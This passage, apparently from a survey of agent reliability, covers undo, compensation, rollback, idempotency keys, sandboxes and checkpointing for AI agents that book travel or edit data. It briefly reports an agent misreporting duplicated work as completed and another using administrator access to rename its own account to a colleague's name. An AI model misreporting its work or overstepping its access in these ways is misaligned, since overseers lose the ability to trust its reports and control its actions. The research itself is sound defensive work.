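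The agents in these results were instructed to make sure every action happened exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a query can resolve. Builders also cannot rely on the agent's own report to find duplicates. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain.

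### Keeping every possible state in view

Zhu and colleagues built a program that prevents an agent from acting on a guess. It keeps a list of every state that fits the evidence so far. When the hotel's refund times out, the list contains the three cases in the first table. After each action or query, the program works out what the agent would have observed in each state and removes the states that don't match:

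new list = { f(s, a) : s is on the old list and obs(s, a) = o }

Here a is the action, f(s, a) is the state that follows if s was the true state, obs(s, a) is what the agent would then observe, and o is what it did observe. An empty list of transfers rules out the case in which the transfer has already happened, but not the other two.

The program allows an action only if it would add no violation, such as a double payment, in any state still on the list. Sending the transfer again would be harmless if the first request had been lost, but it would pay twice if that request were still in flight, so the program blocks it even if the chance of a double payment is 1 percent. The program uses probabilities only to choose among allowed actions. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and no request in flight could still make it fail.

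The first experiment used no language model. Zhu and colleagues wrote 37 situations and compared a planner that looks several steps ahead with three simpler methods. All four methods safely completed 28 of them. The planner's simulated fees were about 2 percent lower than those of one simpler method, but it took 9.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds.

In the second experiment, two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions in 29 of these situations, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next step as well. The program checked every proposal. The models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases with the recommendation and 9 of 58 without it. With only the evidence, they made 399 proposals, and the program blocked 317 of them as unsafe.

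The models needed the blocking, and the advice clearly helped them. But Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the simpler methods, which might have helped just as much. The simpler methods alone may do better than the models with advice. They completed 28 of the 37 situations, and so at least 20 of the 29 that the models faced, while each model completed 15 with advice. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they could make at most eight proposals per situation.

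All of this depends on someone supplying a model of the provider that lists the possible starting states and, for each one, the outcomes and delays of all later attempts. The program only has to work out which listed state is real. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is substantially more information than a service normally declares. The program stops if an observation contradicts every listed state, but it can miss an error in the model. Suppose the model allows at most ten minutes for a transfer, and one takes 20. If the provider shows no transfers after 11 minutes, that is consistent with a listed state in which the request disappeared, so the program would conclude that it had and let the agent pay again.

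### When an undo stops halfway

A timeout during compensation creates the same uncertainty, and Zhu and colleagues treat it as a new unknown, not as a finished rollback. Suppose the traveller's agent has also bought a museum ticket, which nothing else depends on. It starts the rollback at 8 pm, and cancel_hotel times out:

| Booking | State of the undo | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Museum ticket, $60 | Not started | Cancel now |
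| Hotel, HT-58301 | Sent at 8 pm, outcome unknown | Query, then repeat the cancellation if that is safe |
| Flight, FL-7Q2K | Not started | Wait for the hotel |

The agent should first stop every step that depends on the unresolved one. In this example, that means stopping the flight step, because of the possible $90 surcharge on the room. The museum ticket has no such dependency, so the agent can cancel it in the meantime. Like Mnemosyne, Zhu and colleagues' program blocks compensation of an action while another action that depends on it is still in place. Their program also blocks compensation while the dependent action is still running.

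The agent also needs a record of what remains, and must start it before sending anything. *Agent libOS* logs each intended action in advance and marks it as unknown if no confirmed result arrives. After a crash, it does not resend the request. It queries the provider for a receipt if the provider's tool supports that, and it can flag the action as needing attention. A system that logged only confirmed results would have no record of the hotel cancellation.

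Next, the agent can retry the cancellation of HT-58301, which is safe if the hotel ignores a second cancellation of the same booking. The agent must then treat a reply such as "already cancelled" as a success, because its first request may have worked. Repeating the $320 credit to the trip's budget would count it twice unless both requests carried the same idempotency key.

A single undo can also stop partway through. If an agent sends one request to refund 40 guests and the service fails after 20, sending the request again would pay those 20 guests twice. LIMBO includes batch database insertions that fail this way, and four models duplicated rows in 25 percent of the episodes. With keys that let the service resume where it had stopped, they duplicated none. If a service can't resume a batch, the agent can send 40 separate refunds, each with its own key.

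Undo steps that combine several changes are harder to recover. UndoBench interrupted four such tasks, although they were original actions, not undos. Naive retry, keys and a local log recovered none of the runs. A key protects a single request from repetition but does not help complete a change with several parts. The method that queries first recovered every run of one task, where its query showed that the new version of a cloud service was already in place and only the traffic had to be switched over. It recovered none of the other three. In one of them, the interruption had left a lock file that made Git reject further commands, and the method had no way to remove it. An agent may therefore be unable to repair a failure even when it has identified the cause.

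There is very little direct evidence on faults during compensation. One of LIMBO's tasks is to refund a duplicate charge, and some episodes inject the fault into the refund. The stronger models never caused duplicates with actions that are safe to repeat, including this refund, but for the refund that result depends on the billing service refusing to refund a charge twice. One of Zhu and colleagues' situations starts while the removal of an old configuration is still in progress. The two small models completed that situation in none of four attempts without advice and in one of four with advice. Neither result can serve as an error rate for failed compensations.

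If retrying doesn't reveal the outcome, the agent has to hand over to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the requests already sent, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished steps, the actions still allowed, and the resources used so far. For the trip, it should also include the midnight deadline for the flight's full refund. If the hotel has not answered by 11 pm, the cautious rule of never cancelling the flight first would spare the traveller a $90 surcharge but could cost him up to $420. A person can decide to risk the surcharge instead, but only if the request for help arrives before midnight.

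## Testing an undo step before relying on it

For many actions, a builder can test an undo step before relying on it by running it on data that don't matter. Otherwise, the builder may not discover that the step fails until a rollback, when the damage is already done and a refund deadline may be close.

### The round-trip test

A round-trip test runs an action and then its undo step in a test environment and compares the state before and after. For the shop that deactivates its northern customers, the steps would be:

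1. Create a test state, either by copying the real tables or by building small ones with the same structure.
2. Record that state for the final comparison, and keep the record away from the undo.
3. Run the action, including any code that saves old values for the undo, and check that it changed something.
4. Run the undo with only the information it would have in real use: the changed state, the captured prior state and whatever the action returned.
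5. Compare everything that the action or the undo could have changed with the record, including other tables.
6. Repeat from different starting states.

Without the last step, the test can easily miss the error in the shop's plausible undo, which sets every northern customer to active:

| Northern customers at the start | After the action | After the undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 active | 3 inactive | 3 active | Pass |
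| None | None | None | Pass, but nothing was tested |
| 2 active, 1 inactive | 3 inactive | 3 active | Fail |

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar case in Git. A commit adds a set of changes to a project's history, and the documented way to undo it is a "soft reset", which moves the history back without changing the files. In an ordinary project, the reset restored everything they measured. In a project with an unfinished merge of two branches, it restored the history and the files but lost the markers that record the merge. They had labelled commits as exactly restorable, and testing only in an ordinary project would have supported that label.

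In some test runs, another person should also change the same data between the action and the undo. When another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, an undo that went back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The undo passes such a test only if it removes the agent's change and keeps the other person's.

### Choosing what counts as equal

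Exact equality is the strictest comparison and the simplest to define, but it fails an undo for differences that don't matter, such as a new timestamp on a restored file.

EvoUndo ignores such differences in the parts of the state that an action is declared to affect, and requires strict equality everywhere else. It also replaces identifiers that vary between runs with placeholders. Sah and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 300 control runs where only such details varied.

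A comparison can also be too loose. Depending on the operation, GoEx's test for file operations may check only file names. An undo that recreated a deleted report as an empty file would pass that check. The designer should therefore state what the comparison covers, as Waghmare and Sufi do. For Git, they compared the history, the files and the merge markers, but not Git's log of earlier branch positions. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows, but not how the database file stores them.

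Some results of an undo step are hard to check by comparing data. If an action rewrites a customer-service agent's instructions, the builder wants to know whether undoing it brings back the agent's old behaviour, but that behaviour already varied from run to run. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* first measured this variation by running the unchanged agent twice, which gave an agreement score of 0.95. An agent restored from a saved copy matched the original to within a margin of 0.05. When a model had to regenerate the old instructions without seeing them, the resulting agent scored about 0.16 lower than the one restored from the saved copy.

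### When the model also writes the test

GoEx offers a round-trip test for the undo code that its model generates. Copying a whole database for the test would take a lot of resources, so the model writes a miniature one based on the action, the undo and the schema. GoEx runs the action and the undo on this miniature database in a container isolated from the real database, then sends the outcome to the user for a final decision. For file operations, GoEx copies the real folder into the container, but the model still writes the test code. Patil and colleagues don't report how many faulty undos these tests caught.

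This test can miss errors because the same model writes the undo step and chooses the test data. If the undo step doesn't account for customers who were already inactive, the model may well fill its small test table with only active ones. The faulty undo then passes the test.

Using real rows would help. A program could copy a random sample of northern customers into the container without showing them to the model. Of the 300 customers, 40 were already inactive, so the chance that a sample of five contains none of them is:

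(260/300) × (259/299) × (258/298) × (257/297) × (256/296) ≈ 0.49

The test would therefore miss the error about half the time. With 20 different customers, that would fall to about 5 percent. But if only one of the 300 customers had been inactive, a sample of 20 would miss that customer 93 percent of the time. Random samples are much better at finding common exceptions than rare ones. Someone who thinks of closed accounts can test for them by adding a single row to the test data.

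There is good evidence that models repeat their own errors when they write tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and had the models write tests for them. The tests detected 14 percent of the faults when written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and 25 percent when written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code they covered explained it. The study excluded easily detected faults, so both percentages are lower than they would be for typical faults.

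*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a repeated error. A task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always chose equal numbers, and so did the check the model wrote separately, so the wrong program passed.

These studies concern ordinary programming tasks, but they suggest that a model should write the test data in a fresh conversation, without seeing the undo. GoEx instead gives its model both the action and the undo. The builder can also keep the comparison in fixed code. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the expected results that the models wrote into their tests. A round-trip test doesn't need a model to write these, because the expected result is the recorded starting state.

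In one method Dai and colleagues use to reduce repeated errors, a model solves a task and, separately, an inverse version that works backwards from the output. The two usually need different algorithms, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. Checking such pairs for consistency raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16 percent over other methods, including generated tests. An undo is also a kind of inverse, but a model that writes it by looking at the action is not solving the two problems independently.

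### Hidden states and effect tracking

In EvoUndo, a separate program generates the starting states, so the model cannot leave out the awkward ones. In the main experiment, each undo first had to work in all ten development states, which were also used to give the model feedback. It was then tested in 40 hidden states, divided into two groups of 20. The first group varied conditions such as whether a setting already existed or had an extreme value. The second had less familiar structures, such as deeply nested folders or a network port that was already in use. For the shop, a similar program would generate tables with different mixtures of active and inactive customers, but only if its designer had included the status column among the things to vary.

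Varied states are more useful than similar ones. In the later experiment with 300 new tasks, 6.0 percent of the undos that passed ten varied development states failed the hidden test, compared with 11.6 percent of those that passed ten similar states. Of the undos that passed five varied states, 10.1 percent failed.

The model can revise the declared list of effects while repairing an undo, so EvoUndo also tracks the effects itself. It compares complete snapshots from before and after the action and adds any effects recorded while the action ran. To test this, Sah and colleagues removed at least one real effect from each of 300 lists. The tracking flagged all 300 incomplete lists and none of 300 complete ones.

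That perfect score applies to a simulation whose entire state the program can read. The shop could similarly find the cancelled newsletters by comparing every table in its own database, not just the customer table, but it could not take a snapshot of another company's database.

### How many passes are enough

An undo that works in 20 test states may still fail in the next one, so EvoUndo's admission rule uses a lower bound on the success rate. If an undo works in a share p of n states, the bound is:

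p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The bound must be at least 0.85 in each of the two hidden groups. For 19 successes out of 20, it is 0.95 − 1.96 × 0.0487, or about 0.854, which just passes. The table compares this formula, called the Wald interval, with the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1.

| Successes out of 20 | Wald lower bound | EvoUndo's decision | Wilson lower bound |
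|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | Pass | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.85 | Pass | 0.76 |
| 18 | 0.77 | Fail | 0.70 |

For a perfect score, p(1 − p) is zero, so the Wald bound is 1, which wrongly implies that 20 successful tests prove an undo never fails. The Wilson bound is n / (n + 1.96²), which for 20 tests is 20 / 23.84, or about 0.84. A perfect score on 20 states would therefore fall short of 0.85, and an undo would need at least 22 successes without a failure to reach it.

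Sah and colleagues at first mistakenly described their rule as using the Wilson interval. When they rescored the main experiment by applying the Wilson formula to all 40 hidden states together, no decision changed. The two rules can disagree, because an undo with 19 successes in each group passes EvoUndo's rule but fails the pooled Wilson rule, though no undo in the experiment had that result.

If an undo fails in one state in ten and the test results are independent, it has a 35 percent chance of passing all ten development states and a 39 percent chance of passing each hidden group. It would therefore pass all the tests about 5 percent of the time. A model that can submit several versions has more than one chance to get a bad undo accepted.

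Chance also partly explains why stricter tests reject good undos. Sah and colleagues calculate that an undo working in 96 percent of states would fail a test requiring 20 successes out of 20 about 56 percent of the time. On the new tasks, none of the 50 undos for listeners passed all 20 development states, although 32 met the hidden standard.

A threshold of 0.85 may be acceptable for an agent's display settings, but it is too low for customer records with no backup. The success rate also describes only the states that the generator produces, so the bound does not apply to real customers with a status that the generator never uses.

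### Cheaper checks

A builder can catch some errors without a round-trip test, and these checks cost little enough to run before every undo.

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and type validation | A cancellation with no booking reference | A valid reference to the wrong flight |
| Limit on changed rows | An undo that changes 300 customers after an action that changed 260 | An undo that changes the wrong 260 |
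| Dry run | A request that the service would refuse | An accepted request with an unwanted side effect that the preview leaves out |

As in the earlier SQL example, the row limit has to count only the rows whose values change, not every row a statement matches.

A dry run shows what a request would do without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues point out that Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, already offer dry runs for some operations. They propose that other services do the same and show the user a preview of the result for approval.

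In many databases, an agent can do a dry run by starting a transaction, running the undo, inspecting the result and then cancelling the transaction, but it needs to know that its database tool allows this. Waghmare and Sufi tested a SQLite tool that made every update permanent before returning a reply, so cancelling the transaction afterwards could not reverse the update. An agent that tried a dry run with this tool would change the real data.

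### A second model as reviewer

Another inexpensive check is to have a second model read the undo before it runs. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. If each missed a particular kind of error 30 percent of the time, both would miss it 9 percent of the time when their misses were independent, but still 30 percent of the time when they always missed the same errors.

The assumption that separately written programs fail independently did not hold for human programmers either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment that tested it by having 27 programmers write the same program without communicating. Later work by other researchers found that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are related.

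Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a strong model from another company as a reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

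Voting among many models does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so a single dissenting answer can be worth investigating even when the majority agrees. A builder could stop and check an undo step whenever any model flags a problem, though this would cause more false alarms.

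The closest evidence on reviewing is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a study of 900 review sessions on 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that produced the work, in fresh sessions, found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a different model's review raised that to 56.7 percent. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from the second reviewer being more capable rather than different. A smaller model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

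A second review therefore seems worthwhile, but even two models combined missed over 40 percent of the planted errors. None of these studies tested reviews of undo steps. Where a round-trip test is possible, it is stronger evidence than a reviewer's approval because it shows what the undo did in at least some states.

### What a sandbox cannot reproduce

A sandbox is an environment isolated from real systems, such as GoEx's container. It suits databases and files that the builder controls, but it is much less useful for testing the trip's undo steps. In a test against the builder's own imitation of the hotel's service, cancel_hotel will work exactly as the builder expects, but the real hotel may charge a fee that the imitation leaves out or email the guest when the agent cancels. Some companies offer a test version of their service, which is more realistic but may still not apply the same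 refund rules.

The actions of other users are also hard to imitate in a test. A test can include a colleague's edit between the action and the undo, as the Git test did. But Waghmare and Sufi made such edits one at a time, so their tests don't cover a colleague changing a row while the undo is running.

A quick test also doesn't show the effect of elapsed time, because it typically runs the undo seconds after the action, while a real rollback may start the next day. By then the airline no longer offers a full refund, an idempotency key may have expired, and the system may have deleted the saved values. A builder can simulate the delay in a test database by setting its clock forward, but can't do the same in the airline's system.

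For these cases, the builder can prepare a check that runs after the real undo. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that return true, false or unknown and only read data, so an agent can repeat them safely. After a hotel cancellation, the check would look up the reservation and the refund, and it should return unknown while the hotel's records are still updating. The check must also cover everything the undo was meant to do, because one that looked up only the reservation would report success even if the $320 never arrived.

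## Restoring saved state instead of generating an undo

A builder can sometimes avoid generating an undo step. If a database, a version-control system or the agent's runtime (the software that carries out its tool calls) has saved the old state, it can restore it without a model working out how. A runtime can also hold an action's effects until somebody accepts them, so there is nothing to undo if that person rejects them.

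### Reversal or versioning in GoEx

GoEx lets its users choose between the two approaches. Under reversal, the model writes an undo statement. Under versioning, GoEx runs the model's statement inside a database transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. If the user accepts, GoEx commits the transaction. Otherwise the database rolls it back.

Suppose the shop deactivates its northern customers in a versioned database, and the manager rejects the change. The database returns all 300 rows to their earlier state, so the 40 customers who were already inactive stay inactive. It also restores any newsletter subscriptions that a trigger cancelled in the same database. A generated undo could miss both details, but here the model doesn't have to account for them because the database recorded what changed.

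Holding the transaction open may make other people wait. In many databases, they can still read the old values but cannot change the same rows. If the manager takes an hour to decide, an employee who needs to update one of those customers' records waits for an hour. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas because of long waits like this. Patil and colleagues note that reversal scales better because other users can keep working, but that the model's undo may behave unexpectedly.

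The guarantee covers only the database, and it ends once the transaction commits. If the change has already caused another program to send an email, rolling back the rows does not recall the message. The agent's database tool must also be able to keep a transaction open. The SQLite tool cannot, because it commits every update before replying.

For files, GoEx keeps versions in Git. Git only tracks files inside the directory where it is set up, so GoEx confines the agent's work to that directory. Old versions also take up space, and for directories above 200 MB, GoEx may switch by default to Git LFS, an extension for large files. To use less space, Patil and colleagues suggest saving the state only after a group of related actions. The user could then return to the start of a group but not to a point within it.

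### Saved files and later writers

A saved copy can be perfectly accurate and still be the wrong thing to restore. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with text files that an agent had edited and that another writer, in some tests, changed afterwards. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Change after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
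|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Edit to the same line | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

A three-way merge compares two versions of a file with a common starting point. When the merge is used to undo an agent's edit, the starting point is the file as the agent left it, and the two versions are the copy saved before the edit and the current file. A program can combine the two versions' changes if they are in different parts of the file, but a person has to decide how to resolve any that overlap.

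Each result in the table was the same for four versions of the file, which had different characters and line endings. In a fourth test, the system failed to save the old file, so it did not apply the agent's edit.

A merge compares the text but not its meaning. Suppose an agent changes a meeting date in the first paragraph of a plan, and a colleague then writes in the third, "The caterer has confirmed the new date." Undoing the agent's change with a merge would restore the old date and keep the colleague's sentence, which would then be false. Someone may therefore need to read the result even when the merge finds no conflicts.

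The same problem affected several undo steps in Git and SQLite. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of them again with a guard, a check that stops the undo if somebody else has changed the data:

| Undo step | What had changed | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a Git project back by one commit | A contributor had added a later commit | Removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's | No undo, contributor's commit kept |
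| Delete a table the agent had created | Somebody had added a row | Erased the row | No undo, row kept |
| Write an old database value back | Somebody had changed the same row | Not tested | No undo, later value kept |

The guard on the last undo step is part of the database statement itself. In the shop, it could look like this for a customer who was active before the agent's update:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'active'
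WHERE id = 1042 AND status = 'inactive';
```

If an employee has since changed the status to "suspended", the statement matches no rows and leaves the employee's change alone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of statement also restored the right row when someone had edited a different row.

However, comparing values can miss a later decision that produces the same value. If customer 1042 asks to close the account after the agent's update, the status stays "inactive", and the undo would reopen the account. A version number that increases whenever somebody saves the row would reveal the request, provided the shop's software increases it even when the status doesn't change.

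An undo can also lose information even when nobody else has touched the project. Git's soft reset, for example, lost the markers of an unfinished merge. A similar loss occurred with staging, where a user selects the changes for the next commit. When the staged version of a file differed from the one on disk, unstaging the file and staging it again staged the version on disk instead. In both cases, the recovery procedure used less information than it needed.

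These were small artificial examples, and a guard can still fail in practice. If it checks a file and then restores it in a separate step, somebody else can save a change in between. The SQL statement above avoids this by checking and writing in one step. Ordinary files have no equivalent, so the builder would need a lock that every program using the file respects.

### Capturing file changes before they take effect

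Instead of saving the old files, a runtime can keep the new ones apart. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, describe a command developed mainly at Brown University that does this for programs on Linux. A user puts `ef` in front of another command, and ef runs it as follows:

1. It gives the program a private view of the computer's files. The program can read the real files, but anything it writes goes to a separate directory.
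2. If the program deletes a file, ef records the deletion and hides the file from the program, but leaves the real one in place.
3. When the program finishes, ef lists the changes. The user can apply all of them, some of them or none.

In one example, a language model suggests a command for deleting the directory that contains a script. When run from certain locations, the command treats the script's name as a directory and deletes everything the user has permission to delete. If the user runs the command with ef in front of it, they see a list of the files it would remove, including family photos, and can discard the changes. The photos never leave the disk, so the user doesn't need a model or a saved copy to restore them.

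A second program can also run on top of the first program's changes before they are applied, so an agent could install a package, run the tests against it and discard both sets of changes if the tests fail.

Five scripts generated by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long to run under ef as they did directly. Across all 23 benchmark programs, the range was 1.0 to 8.3 times. The largest slowdowns came from short commands such as `cp`, which copies files, when ef also logged every file they opened. In all 23 cases, the output and final files matched those of a normal run once ef had applied the changes.

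The protection mainly covers files. If a program running under ef books a room on the hotel's website, discarding its file changes does not cancel the booking. The user can cut off the program's network access, but then it cannot download packages or make bookings. Lamprou and colleagues designed ef for everyday mistakes and do not claim it can contain a malicious program that tries to escape.

Other people's later edits are still at risk when ef applies a changed file, because it replaces the original with the new version. Going by the published description, if a colleague edits the file while the changes are waiting for approval, applying them would erase that edit. Holding changes longer gives the user more time to inspect them, but also gives other people more time to change the same files.

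### Holding emails until the task succeeds

Some effects have to reach the outside world before the task is finished, while others can wait. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a runtime that treats them differently. Their example is much like the trip, with a flight, a hotel, a car and a confirmation email:

| Type of effect | When the agent makes the call | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
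|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait on the agent's side, such as saving an itinerary file | Hold the change | Apply it | Discard it |
| Reversible by another action, such as booking a hotel | Book at once | Keep the booking | Cancel it |
| Irreversible, such as sending an email | Hold the email | Send it | Discard it |

If the car booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the flight in an order that respects their dependencies, and discards the email. So it still needs somebody to have specified compensations for remote services. It cannot recover the hotel's $40 fee, but it reports such costs to the operator, along with any compensations that failed.

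When Atomix holds an email, it replies to the agent that the message is queued. This works because nothing later in the task depends on the email's delivery. Holding the flight booking wouldn't work, because the hotel gives its lower price only to a guest with a real flight reference.

To test the holding mechanism, Mohammadi and colleagues ran tasks that should have stopped before an email went out. The tasks stopped for five different reasons, including a failed tool, a timeout and outdated data. The table shows how many of the 500 unwanted emails each method sent:

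| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure, as in a saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running the steps again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that should have succeeded, so its result did not come from blocking every email. Two other methods that held emails scored equally well but needed more code for each tool. The result with the wrong class shows how much the outcome depends on the person who labels the tools, and people often disagree about such labels.

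Atomix recovered from failed calls about as well as restoring a checkpoint did. In 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault. Atomix finished 17 tasks cleanly, the checkpoint method finished 16, and no other method finished more than two. The main difference between Atomix and the checkpoint method was therefore in how they handled emails.

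Mohammadi and colleagues also tested agents that work on the same data, such as one cancelling an order while another changes its delivery address. Before Atomix commits a task, it waits until no earlier task can still affect the same order, and it aborts the task if the data the task read have changed. In 100 simulated runs with four agents, Atomix committed no conflicting changes, compared with about five per run without protection. But it can only coordinate changes that pass through it, so an employee who edits the order directly could still cause a conflict.

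Holding several irreversible actions creates another problem, because some may succeed and others fail when they are released. Suppose an agent has to email a contract to a client and transfer a deposit to a supplier, and either both should happen or neither should. Atomix waits until the task is ready and then releases them one after the other. If the transfer fails for good after the email has gone out, nobody can unsend the email. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can solve this from outside those services. The bank and the email service would both have to support preparing the actions and then committing them together.

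*Cordon* (2026) follows a similar plan. It makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, holds external actions in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. This check matters because steps that look harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, reading a salary file and emailing a summary may each be acceptable, but emailing a summary that contains the salaries is not. According to its abstract, Cordon caught violations across steps that existing defences missed.

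### An undo agent with a stack

Cloud software is harder to restore from a single copy because an agent may have to change many parts of a live system while customers are using it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair such systems. Language models diagnose the fault and propose repairs, and a separate undo agent reverses repairs that make things worse. The undo agent uses little intelligence and works through a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first.

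A repair attempt works like this:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity, a score based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the action and the earlier state of the affected part on the stack.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
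4. If the severity is higher or the system has crashed, the undo agent takes each entry off the stack and restores the recorded state.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

This is practical because Kubernetes and similar platforms let an operator describe the desired state of a system, and the platform works towards it. To undo a change, STRATUS can give the platform the old description. STRATUS also refuses destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it.

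Chen and colleagues tested the value of the undo agent on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Make only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Trying again helped very little unless STRATUS first removed the damage from the failed attempt. The difference was large, but the set of problems was small. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one might find the right repair sooner and need the undo less often. The test counts solved problems, so it does not measure how often the undo agent restored the earlier state exactly.

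Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves the system with a higher severity than it had at the start, but they assume that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when an action affects an application's own data or an outside service, and that some operations may need compensation instead. STRATUS uses a lock to stop its own agents from changing the system at the same time, but the lock would not stop a human engineer from making a change.

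The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures. A repair that deletes customer records might trigger no alert, and STRATUS would then keep it. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during the repair. Customers who could not use the service while severity was at 30 still had an outage, even if severity later returned to 15.

### Tasks that span several systems

A single task can change a local file, a database and a remote service, each with different ways of recovering. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier and passing it to each system the task touches, so that the runtime can find everything a failed task wrote. The runtime then restores a saved version if the system keeps one, and otherwise runs a compensation. It must not reset a shared system to an old copy, because that could erase other agents' work.

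The proposal leaves open how much to undo and when an agent should repair a partial result instead of rolling it back. Abandoning the whole trip because no car is available would be simple but wasteful, and reversing only the last tool call might leave in place the mistake that caused the failure.

*Planarian* (2026) aims to present all these systems to the agent as one. Between tool calls, it can record a statepoint, a restorable version of the files, the running programs and the remote service state that the task has affected. An agent can return to a statepoint or start several separate attempts from it. The design also covers remote services that offer no way to save their state. If such a service belongs to another company, though, a rollback can undo only what the service allows, so it cannot recover a non-refundable airfare, for example.

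### The agent's own checkpoint

Many agent frameworks also save checkpoints of the agent itself, including its conversation, plan and memory. These let an agent resume after a crash, but restoring one does not undo what the agent has done in the outside world. Suppose a framework saves a checkpoint, the agent books the $420 flight, and the program crashes before the next save. The restored agent has no record of the booking and may buy a second ticket.

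Here the agent received the airline's reply and the restore erased it, whereas with a lost acknowledgement the reply never reaches the agent. An idempotency key should prevent the second purchase, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why it may fail. The model writes the request again, and the new version may differ. If the software calculates the key from the text of the request, the key may differ too, and the airline will treat the request as a new booking.

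The key and the record of completed actions therefore need to be stored outside the checkpoint, where a restore can't erase them. Waghmare and Sufi cite *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent can retry after a restore.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions. If a manager approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the framework then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the approval looks unused again. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restored system may repeat a payment or bring back a revoked permission.

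Wang and colleagues also examined how often restoring an agent's own state would have been enough. They had Claude, a language model, analyse 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. It judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody restored the agents to check these judgements.

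Restoring only an agent's memory does not reverse the changes it made elsewhere. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and instead of looking up Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring its memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept its new name.

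The timing of errors affects how long a system has to keep its checkpoints. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and its visible result appeared after a median gap of two-thirds of the run. A system that keeps only the last few checkpoints may have none from before the error. If it does have one, restoring it can discard a lot of good work.

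### The model requests a rollback and the runtime performs it

A model can still help decide whether to go back, and how far, without writing the undo. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give an agent a rollback tool that only submits a request:

1. Before every action, the runtime saves the state of the environment and the agent's recent history.
2. The agent requests a rollback, or a scheduled review begins. Reviews become more frequent when the previous one found signs of trouble.
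3. A second model call reviews the run and decides whether to continue or go back.
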